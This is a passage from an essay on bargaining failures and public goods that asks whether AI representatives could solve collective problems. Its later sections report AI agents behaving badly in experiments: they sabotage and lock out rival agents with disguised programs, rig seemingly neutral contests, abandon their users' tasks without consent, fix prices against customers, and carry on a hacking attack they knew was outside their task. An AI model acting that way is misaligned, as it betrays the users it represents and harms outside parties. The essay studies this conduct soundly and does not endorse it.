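*Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and a colleague, describes a trade with much larger gains. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can devote it to a private project that only they care about, such as making copies of themselves, or to a common good that everyone values, such as new civilisations of happy people. Each person values their private project a thousand times as much as the common good.

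If a galaxy's worth of one's own project counts as 1, a galaxy's worth of the common good counts as 0.001. Someone who switches alone gives up 1 and gains 0.001, so nobody switches alone. If all million switch, each gives up 1 and gains a million times 0.001, or 1,000. Each is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though they are all as selfish as before.

A second example has ten billion people and total wealth of $100 trillion. Each person's utility is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)g, where x is the person's spending on basic needs, y is their spending on private projects, and g is everyone's combined spending on the common good.

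| | Basic needs | Private projects | Common good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | $100 trillion less $400 | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners, coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The figures for equal owners follow from what each person gets for an extra dollar.

1. Each person has $10,000. An extra dollar for private projects is always worth 0.025. An extra dollar for basic needs is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400. Without coordination, each person therefore spends $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on private projects.
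2. A dollar for the common good is worth only a five-billionth as much to its giver as a dollar for private projects, so nobody gives one.
3. If everyone agrees to give a dollar, the common good receives $10 billion, which is worth 0.05 to each of them. This is twice what they would get from a dollar for private projects.
4. Each person then spends on basic needs only until an extra dollar is worth 0.05, which happens at $100, and gives the other $9,900 to the common good.

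Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. Everyone owns a ten-billionth of the world's wealth with or without it, so the shares alone don't determine whether the common good receives nothing or $99 trillion.

The agreement is worth making only because more than five billion people can take part. If four billion people owned everything, a dollar from each would be worth 0.02 to each of them, so they would rather keep the money for private projects. For this reason, Forethought favours distributing power widely. It finds it quite plausible that people will value private projects thousands or millions of times as much as common goods, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be in the billions.

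Sharing power widely does not help fund common goods if people can refuse to pay. In the million-person example, someone who keeps a galaxy for a private project while everyone else switches to funding the common good gets a value of about 1,001 instead of 1,000. Governments have usually dealt with this by compelling people to pay, so the essay recommends combining widely shared power with a government that taxes people to fund the common goods they vote for. It warns against giving all individuals complete control over their own resources, and against having millions of independent states that nobody can force to contribute. On this argument, completely secure private holdings can stop their owners from getting what they want.

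### Preferences that undo the result

These results depend on how people's wants change as they get richer. The figures below show the results for several kinds of preference the essay considers, with a total wealth of 200 either held by one person or split equally among a hundred.

| What people want | Share spent on the common good by one owner | By 100 owners without an agreement | By 100 owners with one |
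|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of the common good is always worth 1/50 of a private unit | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both have diminishing returns (utility is √x + √g) | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| Private wants stop at 1 unit, and a unit of the common good is worth 0.005 | 99.5% | 50% | 50% |
| A fixed tenth of wealth goes to the common good | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With diminishing returns, a single owner soon has enough private goods and spends half of the total on the common good. A hundred owners each want their own private goods, so without an agreement they spend almost nothing on the common good. Spreading wealth widely therefore makes the outcome much worse if people cannot coordinate.

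In the third case, wide distribution reduces spending on the common good even if people can coordinate. One owner needs 1 unit to satisfy all private wants and gives away 199. A hundred owners need 100 units to satisfy theirs. An agreement does not change this, because if each owner gave one unit to the common good, the combined gift would be worth only 0.5 to each of them.

In the last case, neither distribution nor coordination has any effect. According to the essay, this fairly describes how people give today, since they rarely give more after learning that a charity achieves a lot per dollar. But this assumes that people also ignore how much others give. In the earlier model of ten groups, each group alone would spend half its wealth on a public good, but it gives less because it counts the others' gifts, and an agreement raises the amount from 9.1 to 50. So an agreement could still help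 people whose giving hardly responds to price, if they give less when others give more.

People may also agree to fund something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Or they might prefer to coordinate within a smaller group. A nationalist who values the nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the good of the world would rather join with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. The national agreement would have a tenth as many contributors, but the nationalist would value each dollar spent a hundred times as much.

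### Staying out of the talks

Everyone in the million-person example would gain from a contract to fund the common good, but people may not sign it unless they are forced to pay. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) divide bargaining into two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. People may stay out at the first stage even if the bargaining at the second works perfectly.

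Suppose that six groups would each gain 4 from a project that costs 10. Any three of them could split the cost and come out ahead by 0.67 each, while the three who stayed out would gain 4 each. Every group would prefer to stay out, as long as three others take part. If the groups can't settle who should take part, and all are equally likely to do so, each takes part about 20% of the time in equilibrium. The project then goes ahead about 9% of the time, although it is worth 24 in total and costs 10.

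The groups may do better if they can try again after a failure, or if some of them are known to be reliable. Dixit and Olson find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small costs of taking part can eliminate the efficient outcome. They describe a kind of coercion that restores efficiency.

Ellingsen and Paltseva give an example in which a good's owner can keep others out. It addresses a point that defenders of the Coase theorem can object to, that nobody has well-defined property rights in a good anyone can enjoy for free. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families buy the good cable together, they gain 8 each. But suppose family A refuses to contribute and waits to buy access from family B later, at a price that splits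 the value of A's access equally between them. B would net 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one. A gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating.

In the later *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen reach a more favourable result for two parties. They find that bargaining is then efficient in all the equilibria they consider plausible, but that with more than two parties it can be inefficient if people are free to stay away. A remedy is for the group to own some assets collectively, so that no individual can use them without the others' agreement. That would reduce what each group controls alone.

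Experiments suggest that people stay away less than the theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment with Dixit and Olson's two stages, where results fell short of full efficiency but by less than expected. In another experiment, however, reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, few people joined a coalition when its members had to do what was best for all of them together.

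Olson's objection to conditional pledges also applies to a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign, since anyone whose signature is not needed has a reason to withhold it. Forethought models a thousand people who value the common good 1% as much as their private projects and can each promise a dollar, payable only if at least 900 sign. In equilibrium, each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract takes effect only a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the common good a thousandth of a per cent as much as their private projects, the contract almost never takes effect, although success would give each of them $900 in benefits for a dollar. Forethought also raises the concern that people might one day alter their own values to stop caring about the common good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

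### Private information

Complete information became a standard condition of the Coase theorem after Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1983. They considered one buyer and one seller, neither of whom knows what the item is worth to the other or can be sure that a sale would benefit both. They proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them.

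Two sides can miss a worthwhile deal because each can gain by misleading the other. Suppose one lab would lose between 0 and 100 by waiting a year, and a group of worried citizens would gain between 0 and 100 from the delay, with all values equally likely. Only the lab knows its loss, and only the citizens know their gain, so the lab will exaggerate its loss and the citizens will understate their gain. Waiting would be worthwhile in half of all cases, but even under the best possible procedure, they make a deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 25, which happens in 28% of cases. Because these are the most valuable cases, the deals still capture 84% of the total possible gain.

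Losing a sixth of the possible gains would hardly ruin the future, but many agreements have more than two parties. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) analyze groups whose members have private information. A group succeeds only if a certain fraction of its members take part at some sacrifice to themselves. As the group grows, the best arrangement becomes almost certain either to succeed or to fail, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls.

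Moral trade has its own version of this problem, which Ord calls *counterfactual trust*. Rebecca can check that Christopher sent his $1,000 to Oxfam, but she cannot check that he would otherwise have given it to the gun control charity. If he was going to support Oxfam anyway, she has given up her own donation for nothing. People might also start doing things that others consider terrible, hoping to be paid to stop.

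### Promises that cannot bind

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war. War destroys things, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to war. He argued that private information or a side's inability to commit to keeping the deal can prevent such a settlement.

Suppose two states, A and B, share an income of 100 a year for ten years. If they go to war, each loses 10 and the winner takes all the income from then on. They are equally strong this year, but from next year A would have an 80% chance of winning.

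1. If B attacks now, it can expect half of 1,000, less 10, or 490.
2. If B waits, A could at most let it have all 100 this year.
3. Next year A could expect 80% of the remaining 900, less 10, from a war, which is 710. It will therefore never leave B more than 190.
4. B can get at most 290 by waiting, so it attacks.

Both would have preferred to split every year's income equally, which would give each 500. A would promise this today, but B knows that A will gain by breaking the promise next year.

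Stable shares of resources would keep one side from outgrowing the other, which is the most obvious cause of this problem. However, bargaining strength can shift even if shares don't. A new weapon might suit one group's land or industry better than another's. A group that closes its AI laboratories under a treaty might keep all its money but lose the experienced staff it would need if the others resumed work.

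Outside enforcement can make promises binding. Ord suggests that people who trade for moral reasons could deposit money with a third party and lose it if they broke the deal. Two companies can rely on a court to enforce a deal, but the most powerful groups may have no higher authority to hold the deposit.

### Threats by a minority

A group can also improve its bargaining position by making the fallback worse for everyone. In Christiano's example, a minority has 1% of the world's resources but can destroy the world. Without the threat, the majority's fallback is 99 and the minority's is 1. If the minority can convince everyone that it will destroy the world unless it gets its way, both fallbacks drop to 0, and Nash's rule gives each side 50.

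Strategy-stealing does not protect the majority here. The majority could make the same threat, but this would not improve its position, because both sides would already get nothing if talks failed. The majority's best defence is to doubt the threat. A minority that carried it out would lose its own 1%, so once the majority had refused, the minority would be better off backing down. The danger is greater if the minority cares little about what it would lose, or has built a weapon that goes off automatically unless the majority gives in. The majority could commit itself in advance to never giving in, but the world would end if the minority had also committed itself to carrying out the threat.

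Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the argument to threats that target what people value. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Bob will probably think the world is worse with Alice in it, whether or not he pays. On moral views that count suffering much more heavily than happiness, a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with scruples could lose most of their resources to those willing to make threats.

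Many societies prohibit extortion, and groups might agree to do the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that such a legal system would be stable or acceptable to everyone, since it would hurt those who profit from threats. The size of the risk is very uncertain, because they admit they have not studied threats closely and researchers publish little about them for fear of encouraging them. But efficient bargaining does not always produce a proportional result. In the example of the 1%, if the majority gives in to the threat, nothing is destroyed and the outcome may well be efficient, but the minority gets half of everything.

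### The Montreal Protocol

Despite these obstacles, states have made a bargain that protects a global public good. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and later amendments turned the limits into bans. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it.

A country that stayed out of the protocol could have benefited from the recovering ozone layer while still selling cheap CFCs, perhaps to customers whose countries had restricted them. The protocol's trade measures removed much of this advantage. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from outsiders from 1990 and, later, exports to them. They also had to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The measures were aimed at free-riders, so outsiders that could show they were complying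 with the limits were exempt.

The effect of such measures depends on how many countries have joined. Suppose each of ten countries loses 2 by cutting its emissions, after counting the benefit to itself, and gains 0.5 from each country it trades with. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If six of the other nine have joined, a country that joins them gets 3 from trade instead of 1.5, and the extra 1.5 is less than the 2 it loses by cutting emissions. If seven have joined, it gets 3.5 instead of 1, and the extra 2.5 is more than it loses. Once there are eight members, none gains by leaving, and the last two want to join. With few members, however, the same trade measures would discourage countries from joining.

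The protocol dealt with this by taking effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for at least two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. It met both conditions in time to take effect in January 1989. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for the poorer countries' transition. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help. The richer countries in effect made the kind of side payment that Coase's argument predicts.

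The circumstances were unusually favourable. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were developing substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cuts would be worth their cost to the United States even if no other country joined, which made the country a privileged group in Olson's sense. An agreement to slow AI would have fewer of these advantages, since the leading developers see speed as valuable in itself and nobody can offer them a close substitute. Trade measures might still help if the members controlled something outsiders needed, such as advanced chips.

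Trade measures also make membership less than fully voluntary. Outsiders were free to refuse, but the members had made refusal more expensive. This is closer to the coercion that Dixit and Olson recommend than to the voluntary bargaining that Coase's theorem describes.

### Taxes and votes

A government that taxes people to fund common goods goes further, because citizens cannot refuse at all. Some economists nevertheless regard politics as a form of exchange. In *The Coase Theorem and the Theory of the State*, James Buchanan extends Coase's reasoning from markets to other institutions, still assuming that bargaining has no transaction costs. If citizens could trade votes and make side payments freely, the losers from a wasteful law could pay its supporters to drop it, as the nine groups could pay the tenth to give up its fast AI system.

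In practice, some people find it much easier to bargain than others. The economist Randall Holcombe argues that those who can bargain easily negotiate public policy among themselves, while the difficulty of bargaining excludes everyone else, and that this separates an elite from the masses. The deals can then be efficient for the negotiators and bad for those excluded. A small group can have less influence than its share of wealth suggests simply because its members are too scattered to negotiate.

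Unlike a bargain, a vote can also make someone who objects worse off. In the example with ten billion people, suppose one person cares only about basic needs and private projects. No voluntary agreement could leave this person with a utility below 260, but if a majority votes to tax everyone $9,900 for the common good, their utility falls to 10. Majorities can also forbid things. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which some hedonists might consider among the best things money can buy.

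Requiring unanimous consent would protect objectors, but it would let any group block any tax, and few common goods would get funded. *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) suggests a compromise in which people agree unanimously, in advance, to let later majorities impose taxes within certain limits. People who would reject a particular tax might still accept this arrangement because they expect to gain more from the votes they win than they lose from the others. Founding such a state would then be a bargain, and each group could fall back on its own share if they failed to agree.

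Once founded, though, the state can steer outcomes without anyone's continued consent. Citizens born later never took part in the bargain, and a majority may tax them for purposes the founders would have refused. This power also lets the state do what voluntary contracts cannot, which is to collect from people who would rather leave the cost to others and to change course without buying every owner's agreement.

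Such a state need not change the distribution of wealth. The tax of $9,900 takes 99% from every person, so each still owns a ten-billionth of what remains in private hands. But voters now decide how to use almost all of the wealth that individual owners used to control.

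## Whether capable AI representatives would solve collective problems

Taxes and votes can help when bargaining fails, and better negotiators might help too. People tire of negotiating, misjudge each other and cannot deal with thousands of partners at once. An AI representative is an AI system that acts and negotiates faithfully for one person or group, and it could have none of these weaknesses. If everyone had one and kept their assets, it might seem much safer to assume that bargaining is efficient.

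### The dispute between Greenblatt and Duvenaud

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects capable AI representatives to prevent most of the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. David Duvenaud, one of those colleagues, doubts that they would be enough.

Greenblatt expects people to act mainly from a wish to keep their own power, so his argument does not depend on them coordinating. For example, if a company's directors plan to hand all decisions to machines that no human can overrule, a shareholder's AI system can point this out, and the shareholder can vote against the plan for purely selfish reasons. The other shareholders have the same reason to vote against it.

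One critic replied with a contest between two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible within a week. Team B asks for the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the critic expects A to win, with no humans in control of it. Greenblatt answered that B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does and let the humans decide later how to use what it gains. This is the strategy-stealing argument again, and it holds under the assumption of stable shares.

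He accepts that people could waste resources competing, and that many could die in conflicts during the transition to advanced AI. He also accepts that, in principle, everyone's pursuit of power could harm others so much that nobody kept anything worth having, but he has not seen a plausible account of how this would happen. He claims only that some humans would still control most of what was left. By that standard, ten human groups in an arms race that none of them can end are not disempowered.

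For Duvenaud, the crux is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and he is not certain of the answer. He imagines local communities in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, but they might instead each rush to commit to a tough position before the others can.

Suppose two communities would have 100 units to divide if they ended their arms race, and would normally agree on 50 each. Now suppose each community's diplomat can bind itself in advance to reject any share below 70. If only one diplomat does this, the other side's best option is to accept the remaining 30. If both do, the talks fail and each side gets 20.

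1. If the other side commits with probability p, committing is worth 20p + 70(1 − p), or 70 − 50p.
2. Not committing is worth 30p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 20p.
3. These are equal when p is 2/3, so in equilibrium each side commits two thirds of the time.
4. Both commit 4/9 of the time. The arms race therefore continues in 44% of cases, and each side expects about 37 instead of 50.

Binding commitments have left both sides worse off, but a more sophisticated kind of commitment would fix this. Suppose each diplomat can inspect the other, and promises to accept 50 if the other makes the same promise and to hold out for 70 otherwise. Neither can then do better than 50. So whether smarter diplomats help may depend on whether they learn to verify promises before they learn to make threats.

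In a 2023 debate, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, Wei Dai suggested a more drastic solution in which AI systems could merge by jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. If both communities handed their weapons to such a successor, neither could break the deal later, which would remove one of Fearon's causes of war. But each would also have given up its separate share in exchange for influence over the successor's values, so the owners would need great confidence in the successor their diplomats had built.

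Duvenaud also worries about diplomats of unequal skill. The less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear it would eventually leave them with nothing. That fear could be reasonable even if the communities they represent own equal amounts.

His other example is a population of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely represent them, but the advocates cannot create wealth as well as people who work only for themselves. Taxes and rival bids for the land keep rising until even monkeys with investments have to sell, and then rent bankrupts them. The monkeys lose their share of resources, so the example is a fair objection to the idea that good representation protects property. Monkeys who kept their forest might still have to breathe the city's smoke, which the example doesn't address.

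### Coordination among a few leaders

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects coordination to be fairly easy because few people need to take part. He thinks a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the dominant states, and the states can regulate the companies. These leaders deal with each other repeatedly, so each can retaliate if another breaks an agreement. If alignment is solved, they can also ask truthful AI systems whether they will lose power if they continue on their present course.

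The repeated contest described earlier supports his view, since two rivals need less patience than ten to sustain an agreement. But a leader who expects one breakthrough to bring a permanent lead has no reason to fear retaliation in later rounds, and a truthful adviser would have to confirm this.

As a worst case, Davidson imagines leaders sheltering in a bunker, or living on as digital copies, while their AI delegates compete fiercely outside. The leaders would then take control of whatever the delegates had won. This might well keep them in power, but it would not protect anything the competition destroyed. Even if the leaders reach an agreement, it might serve only the people who negotiated it.

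### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch worries about competition that continues regardless of who takes part. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a *production web*. Companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster and faster, until together they can make everything they need without human help. Their goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove in court that the companies do harm, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Even the directors cannot tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer do, people depend on them too much to stop them, and production eventually uses up the farmland, water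 and oxygen that humans need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks that automate rather than lose their customers, but the ending is the same. He compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Correcting a single AI system or company may have just as little effect, so he wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align each system.

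Christiano objected that a company whose AI serves its shareholders has no reason to maximise production for its own sake. He thought the AI systems in the story seemed not to be aligned with their owners. If they were aligned, the story described a serious bargaining failure, which Critch had assumed without explaining. Christiano added that competition might force everyone to invest as efficiently as possible for a long time without determining what they finally do with the proceeds.

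Critch accepted that this would be a failure of collective bargaining. He replied that organisations whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to beat those with other aims, such as good relationships between parents and children. The others can often keep up most easily by copying such organisations or investing in them. This puts more resources behind the same aim, and organisations that share an aim cooperate easily. If he is right, strategy-stealing strengthens the process it was meant to withstand.

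Stable shares and faithful AI make the end of Critch's story much less likely, because owners could order their companies to stop before the air ran out. They do less to prevent its earlier stages. If a hundred companies drain the same river, the owners of one can prevent only about a hundredth of the damage by holding back, and they may lose customers to the other ninety-nine.

### Experiments with shared resources

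Researchers have begun to test how AI agents handle collective problems. An early example is GovSim, a simulation published by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in 2024, in which agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a shared resource such as a fishery or pasture. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, and the others failed mostly because they did not think through the long-term effects of what they took. Those models are now long out of date, but newer ones can make the same mistake.

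Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of the same model manage electricity for four users with a shared reserve. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going and could not communicate with the others. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve in each round. When the reserve could replace at least that much per round, all three models tested preserved it. When it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they asked for too much early on, and by rounds 5 to 7 of 24 the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest.

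Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the agents did. More far-sighted agents could therefore have prevented the loss without cooperating, which supports the hopeful answer to Duvenaud's question.

Far-sightedness helps less in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told three models to write selfish or public-spirited strategies for repeated games and turn them into code. They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of these attitudes, and who tended to copy users with better results. The agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

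In the first game below, players contributed to a public good. In the second, everyone benefited if at least half of the group contributed. In the third, players drew on a renewable resource. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
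| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold for a shared benefit | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone in the group gets an equal share. A player who contributes 1 therefore gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more by chance, so a few consist entirely of cooperators. These groups do well, and others imitate them.

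Copying more successful users is a form of strategy-stealing, and in the large groups it eliminated most of the possible gains. The selfish agents were faithful in a narrow sense, because they did what their users had asked. The results varied a lot between models. In the public goods game, the selfish strategies from Google's Gemini cooperated enough to keep welfare high, while those from OpenAI's GPT led to nearly the worst possible outcome. Willis and colleagues did not let the agents talk, so their experiment is better evidence of the need for bargaining than of how well AI would bargain.

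### Unequal powers and new laws

Borah tested what happens when one agent has more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a limit of $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. A dollar is worth about 33 cents to an agent that takes it, and 25 cents to each of the four agents if it stays in the pool. Taking a dollar therefore gains an agent about 8 cents in that round and costs the other three a total of 75 cents.

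In the equal version, all four agents choose at once, and none can take more than $30. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king first announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it. The table shows, for six of the eleven models, the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

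| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only five runs, but across all eleven models the survival rate was on average 65% lower in the unequal versions. The kings often hurt themselves too. Four equal GPT-5 agents earned an average total of 925, or about 231 each. When one of them was king, the four together earned only 185, so even a king who received the entire sum would have earned more as an equal.

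Poor reasoning does not explain these failures. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, but its pool never survived past the first round with a king. GPT-5 also did worse under a king than the older GPT-4o. Secure property would stop a king from seizing what others own, but a group can have similar power over something nobody owns. For example, an upstream country can drain a river without touching its neighbours' wealth.

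Agents might do better if they could change the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse*, Rehm (2026) gave five agents a shared fishery for twelve rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round. The agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. Rehm ran the experiment five times with each of eight models.

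When the fishery could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, law-making raised the share of communities that lasted without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, though this difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the supply fell to 28, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

The agents could find ways to reduce demand, and often proposed expelling a member. Across all the fisheries, only 1.6% of these laws passed when a preview named the member to be expelled. Rehm then put a single law to many votes. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove at once, but 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. The agents' decisions thus depended heavily on how the question was presented, which is worrying in a representative.

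Starting the poorest fishery with a treasury of 100 units raised the share of communities that survived without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. Ten of the forty communities kept all five members by passing laws to share out the treasury. Letting the agents reason for longer raised survival by the same amount, but every community that succeeded this way removed someone. Agreement seems much easier when there is a surplus to divide. This is encouraging for a richer future, but more wealth cannot give each of two rivals military superiority over the other.

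### Agents with opposing instructions

The agents in these experiments do not represent real people, and few of them have directly opposing instructions. The closest test of rival representatives is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each of several models, and each run lasted four hours.

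With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs, sometimes disguised as harmless software, that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

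This is strong evidence that some conflicts get easier to settle as models improve, but it does not show that intelligence alone is the reason. The most capable models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness and other abilities do not necessarily improve together. Each agent also dealt with copies of itself, whereas real representatives may come from competing companies.

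Some truces went against the users' interests. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up the task their users had set them, although no user had agreed to the contest. An agent that gives up its user's task to make peace is not representing that user faithfully, even if the peace is worth having.

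AI agents can also cooperate against people outside the talks, such as customers, who would then be better off with less capable bargainers. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete to sell goods that cost each of them the same. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny.

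A large group's representative would probably be a team of agents, and a team can be less faithful than its members would be alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on twelve tasks where business goals conflicted with ethics. Teams built from Anthropic's Opus 4.1 served the business goals better but followed the model's ethical guidelines less closely. In the ten consulting tasks, teams scored 2.9 points lower than single agents for ethics on a seven-point scale, or 2.3 lower excluding refusals. Agents with narrow tasks failed to consider the overall task, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns.

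With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and a hospital task but persisted in a news recommendation task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues gave all the agents in a team the same goal, so their results concern faithfulness within one party and don't cover bargaining between rivals.

Something similar can happen outside the laboratory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

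### Cheap bargaining and free-riding

The hopeful case is mainly that AI agents could lower *transaction costs*, the costs of finding everyone a decision affects, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. These costs often exceed what the deal is worth. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists, predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK research agency ARIA, similarly imagines agents that faithfully represent people and cheaply negotiate and verify deals for them.

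In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has an AI advocate that knows their preferences in detail. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. If a child has asthma, the family's agent charges delivery trucks more to use their street, and the truck's agent compares the residents' fees with the cost of a detour. A neighbour in labour gets through free. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly.

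Agents that negotiate instantly can still behave strategically. Suppose a truck driving down a street does 10 cents of harm to each of 20 households, or $2 in total. A detour would cost between $0 and $10, with all values equally likely, and only the truck's agent has the figure. Ideally, the truck would use the street whenever the detour would cost more than $2.

| How the households set their fees | Total fee | Chance that the truck uses the street |
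|---|---|---|
| Each charges only for the harm it suffers | $2.00 | 80% |
| All of them form a club that charges the most profitable fee | $6.00 | 40% |
| Each agent charges the fee that is best for its own household | $9.62 | 4% |

In the last case, each agent asks for about 48 cents because it ignores the income the other households lose when the truck turns away. The agents lose nearly every worthwhile deal, even though all 20 are faithful and negotiation costs nothing.

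Krier anticipates that some people will hold out for absurd prices, and suggests that neighbours form bargaining clubs that make a single offer on behalf of all their members. Krier argues that members would have no reason to exaggerate, because they would all receive the same price and an inflated demand might make the deal fail. But if every member has to agree, the most demanding one sets the price and can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three homeowners would accept a new building in return for 10, 20 and 30, and the developer would pay up to 150 in total. If they all state their true prices, they receive 30 each. If the third claims to need 45, all three receive 45, and the developer still goes ahead because the total is only 135.

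Krier also proposes charging people a regular fee on the price they claim. At a rate of 1%, someone who demanded $10 million to accept a development would pay $100,000 a year, which would discourage exaggeration. Any coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate the people who lose by the veto. Both ideas could work, but they resemble taxes more than voluntary exchange, because somebody has to make people pay. Krier leaves some community questions to a vote in which everyone counts equally, and concedes that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.

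Free-riding is an even harder problem for voluntary deals. If the factory has a legal right to pollute, the 10,000 residents would have to pay for a filter themselves. Faithful agents will see the advantage of staying out of the deal as clearly as the groups in Dixit and Olson's model, and capable ones will be better at predicting whether the others will pay. Making the talks free gives no one a reason to join them. The same problem would affect a moral public good with billions of potential contributors.

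AI agents could also check who had paid and refuse later deals with those who had not, although Anthropic notes that today's agents have no reputation to lose. They could design a compulsory scheme that nearly everyone would prefer to dirty air, and explain it to residents before a vote.

Similarity between agents might also help, though it doesn't guarantee cooperation. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their part of a project. If all 10,000 residents used the same model, each agent might reason that the others would decide as it did, so there would be no filter if it stayed out. Anthropic tested something close to this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it. The agents could communicate, and they all settled on betraying each other at the same time.
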